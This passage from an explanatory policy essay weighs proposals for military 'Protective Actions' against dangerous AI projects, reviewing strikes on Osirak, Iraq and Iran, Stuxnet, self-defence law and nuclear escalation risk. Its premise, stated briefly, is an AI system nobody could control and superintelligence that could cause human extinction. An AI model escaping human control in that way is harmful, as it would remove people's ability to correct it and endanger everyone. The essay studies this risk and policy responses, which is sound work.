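Two other proposals would rely less on attacks. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and greater resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would strengthen the country's AI industry and supply chains so that an attacker had less to gain. This might reassure a government that mainly feared falling behind, but it would offer little protection against an AI system that nobody could control.

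### What force achieved in Iraq and Iran

Israel bombed and destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, shortly before it was due to start operating. But historians who have studied Iraqi records argue that the attack persuaded Saddam Hussein to commit far more people and money to a secret nuclear weapons programme. Iraq ended that programme only in 1991, after it lost the Gulf War, and UN inspectors then spent years finding and dismantling the facilities.

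Iraq obstructed the inspectors, and in December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed about 100 Iraqi targets over four days. The inspectors had left just before the bombing, and Iraq kept inspectors out for almost four years, during which foreign governments knew much less about what it was doing. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded, claiming among other things that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. American investigators later found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart it. Inspections and sanctions had worked better than most governments realised.

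Sabotage achieved less but did not start a war. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly created, attacked Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in about 2009 and 2010. It changed the speed of the centrifuges until they broke, while the control room's screens showed normal readings. MIRI estimates that the worm damaged around 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. The worm also spread to tens of thousands of computers elsewhere.

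In June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites and killed at least a dozen nuclear scientists. Nine days later the United States bombed three sites, including the Fordow enrichment plant, which Iran had built inside a mountain. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the plants. An early American intelligence assessment suggested that they had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by only months, while the Pentagon later estimated a delay of up to two years.

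The strikes destroyed a great deal of equipment, but outsiders lost track of Iran's most highly enriched uranium. The IAEA estimated that before the strikes Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July 2025. By November, inspectors had been unable to check the stockpile for five months.

The loss of hardware from a strike on a data centre might last longer than from a strike on centrifuges, because a country under strict export controls might be unable to replace 10,000 destroyed AI chips for years. But trained models are easier to save than centrifuges. If the developer had stored a copy of the weights in another city, it could continue its work on whatever chips it had left. The attacker might never learn whether there was a copy, especially if the target expelled all inspectors after the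 attack.

Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the 1998 bombing and the 2025 strikes as precedents for Protective Actions. They note that a precedent shows only that governments can take a measure, not that it will succeed. These cases suggest that force can set a programme back by months or years, but that the setback lasts only if inspectors can return afterwards.

### Is a pre-emptive strike lawful?

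The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, though the United States or China could veto this. Article 51 also preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". The MIRI draft relies on this article and claims that the scale and speed of the threat from ASI may require a country to act first.

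Some lawyers think self-defence can begin only after an attack has started. Many others accept that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent. They often cite a formula that Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, used in the 1840s when he wrote to Britain about its destruction of the *Caroline*, a steamboat carrying supplies to Canadian rebels. He said the need for self-defence must be instant and overwhelming, leaving no other choice and no time to deliberate. Few accept a right to attack to prevent a danger that may arise months or years later, although the United States claimed something close to this in 2002.

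A training run is not an armed attack, and the finished model might never harm anybody. A country that bombed a data centre to stop a training run would have a weak case under the usual rules on self-defence. Supporters of a strike would say those rules only work if the victim survives the first attack. If ASI could kill everyone before anyone could respond, a right to self-defence that began with its first attack would be useless. Hendrycks and Khoja go further and argue that a bid for total dominance through ASI can itself count as an act of war. They expect international norms to change as governments come to understand the danger.

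Past reactions offer only limited support for a right to strike first. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack on Osirak, with the United States voting in favour. In 2025 the United States justified its strikes on Iran as collective self-defence with Israel, but many legal scholars disagreed, and China condemned the strikes as a violation of the UN Charter. To sign the MIRI draft, China would have to accept a broader right to strike first than the one it rejected in 2025.

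Countries could perhaps consent in advance to the limited use of force on their own territory by joining the agreement. Lawyers disagree about how far such consent can go, and a government could withdraw it once an attack was under way. A treaty also cannot take away the rights of countries that never signed it, so attacking one of them would need a separate justification, even if many other countries had approved the agreement.

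### Could a strike start a nuclear war?

Iran had no nuclear weapons when the United States struck it in June 2025. It responded by firing missiles at an American base in Qatar, after giving warning, and a ceasefire followed within days. China had about 600 nuclear warheads that year, and the United States had several thousand. Leaders in either country who saw incoming missiles would have to decide within minutes whether the targets were data centres or their nuclear forces.

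*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls destroying data centres a dramatic escalation from current US-China relations and notes that even past sabotage has mostly happened in wartime. AI is also becoming part of the economy and the armed forces, so a strike could do more damage than the attacker intended. If a data centre used to train a forbidden model also processed radar warnings, destroying it might look like the start of a nuclear attack.

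Nuclear powers have sometimes fought without using nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan, for example, exchanged missile and air strikes for four days in May 2025 and then agreed to a ceasefire. Such cases are some evidence that a limited attack need not lead to nuclear war, but there are too few of them to show that the risk is small. India was also not trying to stop a project that it thought could destroy India.

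How much risk a government should accept in striking a secret AI project depends largely on how dangerous it thinks the project is. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the intelligence about the project is right, and a 50% chance that a strike would permanently stop the project if it exists. If the project had a 10% chance of causing human extinction, the strike would reduce the risk of extinction by 3 percentage points (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1). Many people would not accept even a 2% chance of nuclear war for that reduction. If the project had a 90% chance of causing extinction, the strike would reduce the risk by 27 points, and the case for it would look much stronger.

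Much of the disagreement over Protective Actions comes from how people weigh the danger of ASI against the danger of an air strike. Supporters who think ASI built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone can regard a strike as the lesser danger. People who think the chance is small, or who doubt that intelligence agencies could identify the right building, will see the strike as the greater one. Unless Chinese leaders also shared the supporters' view, their promise not to retaliate could not be relied on if an American missile hit a Chinese data centre.
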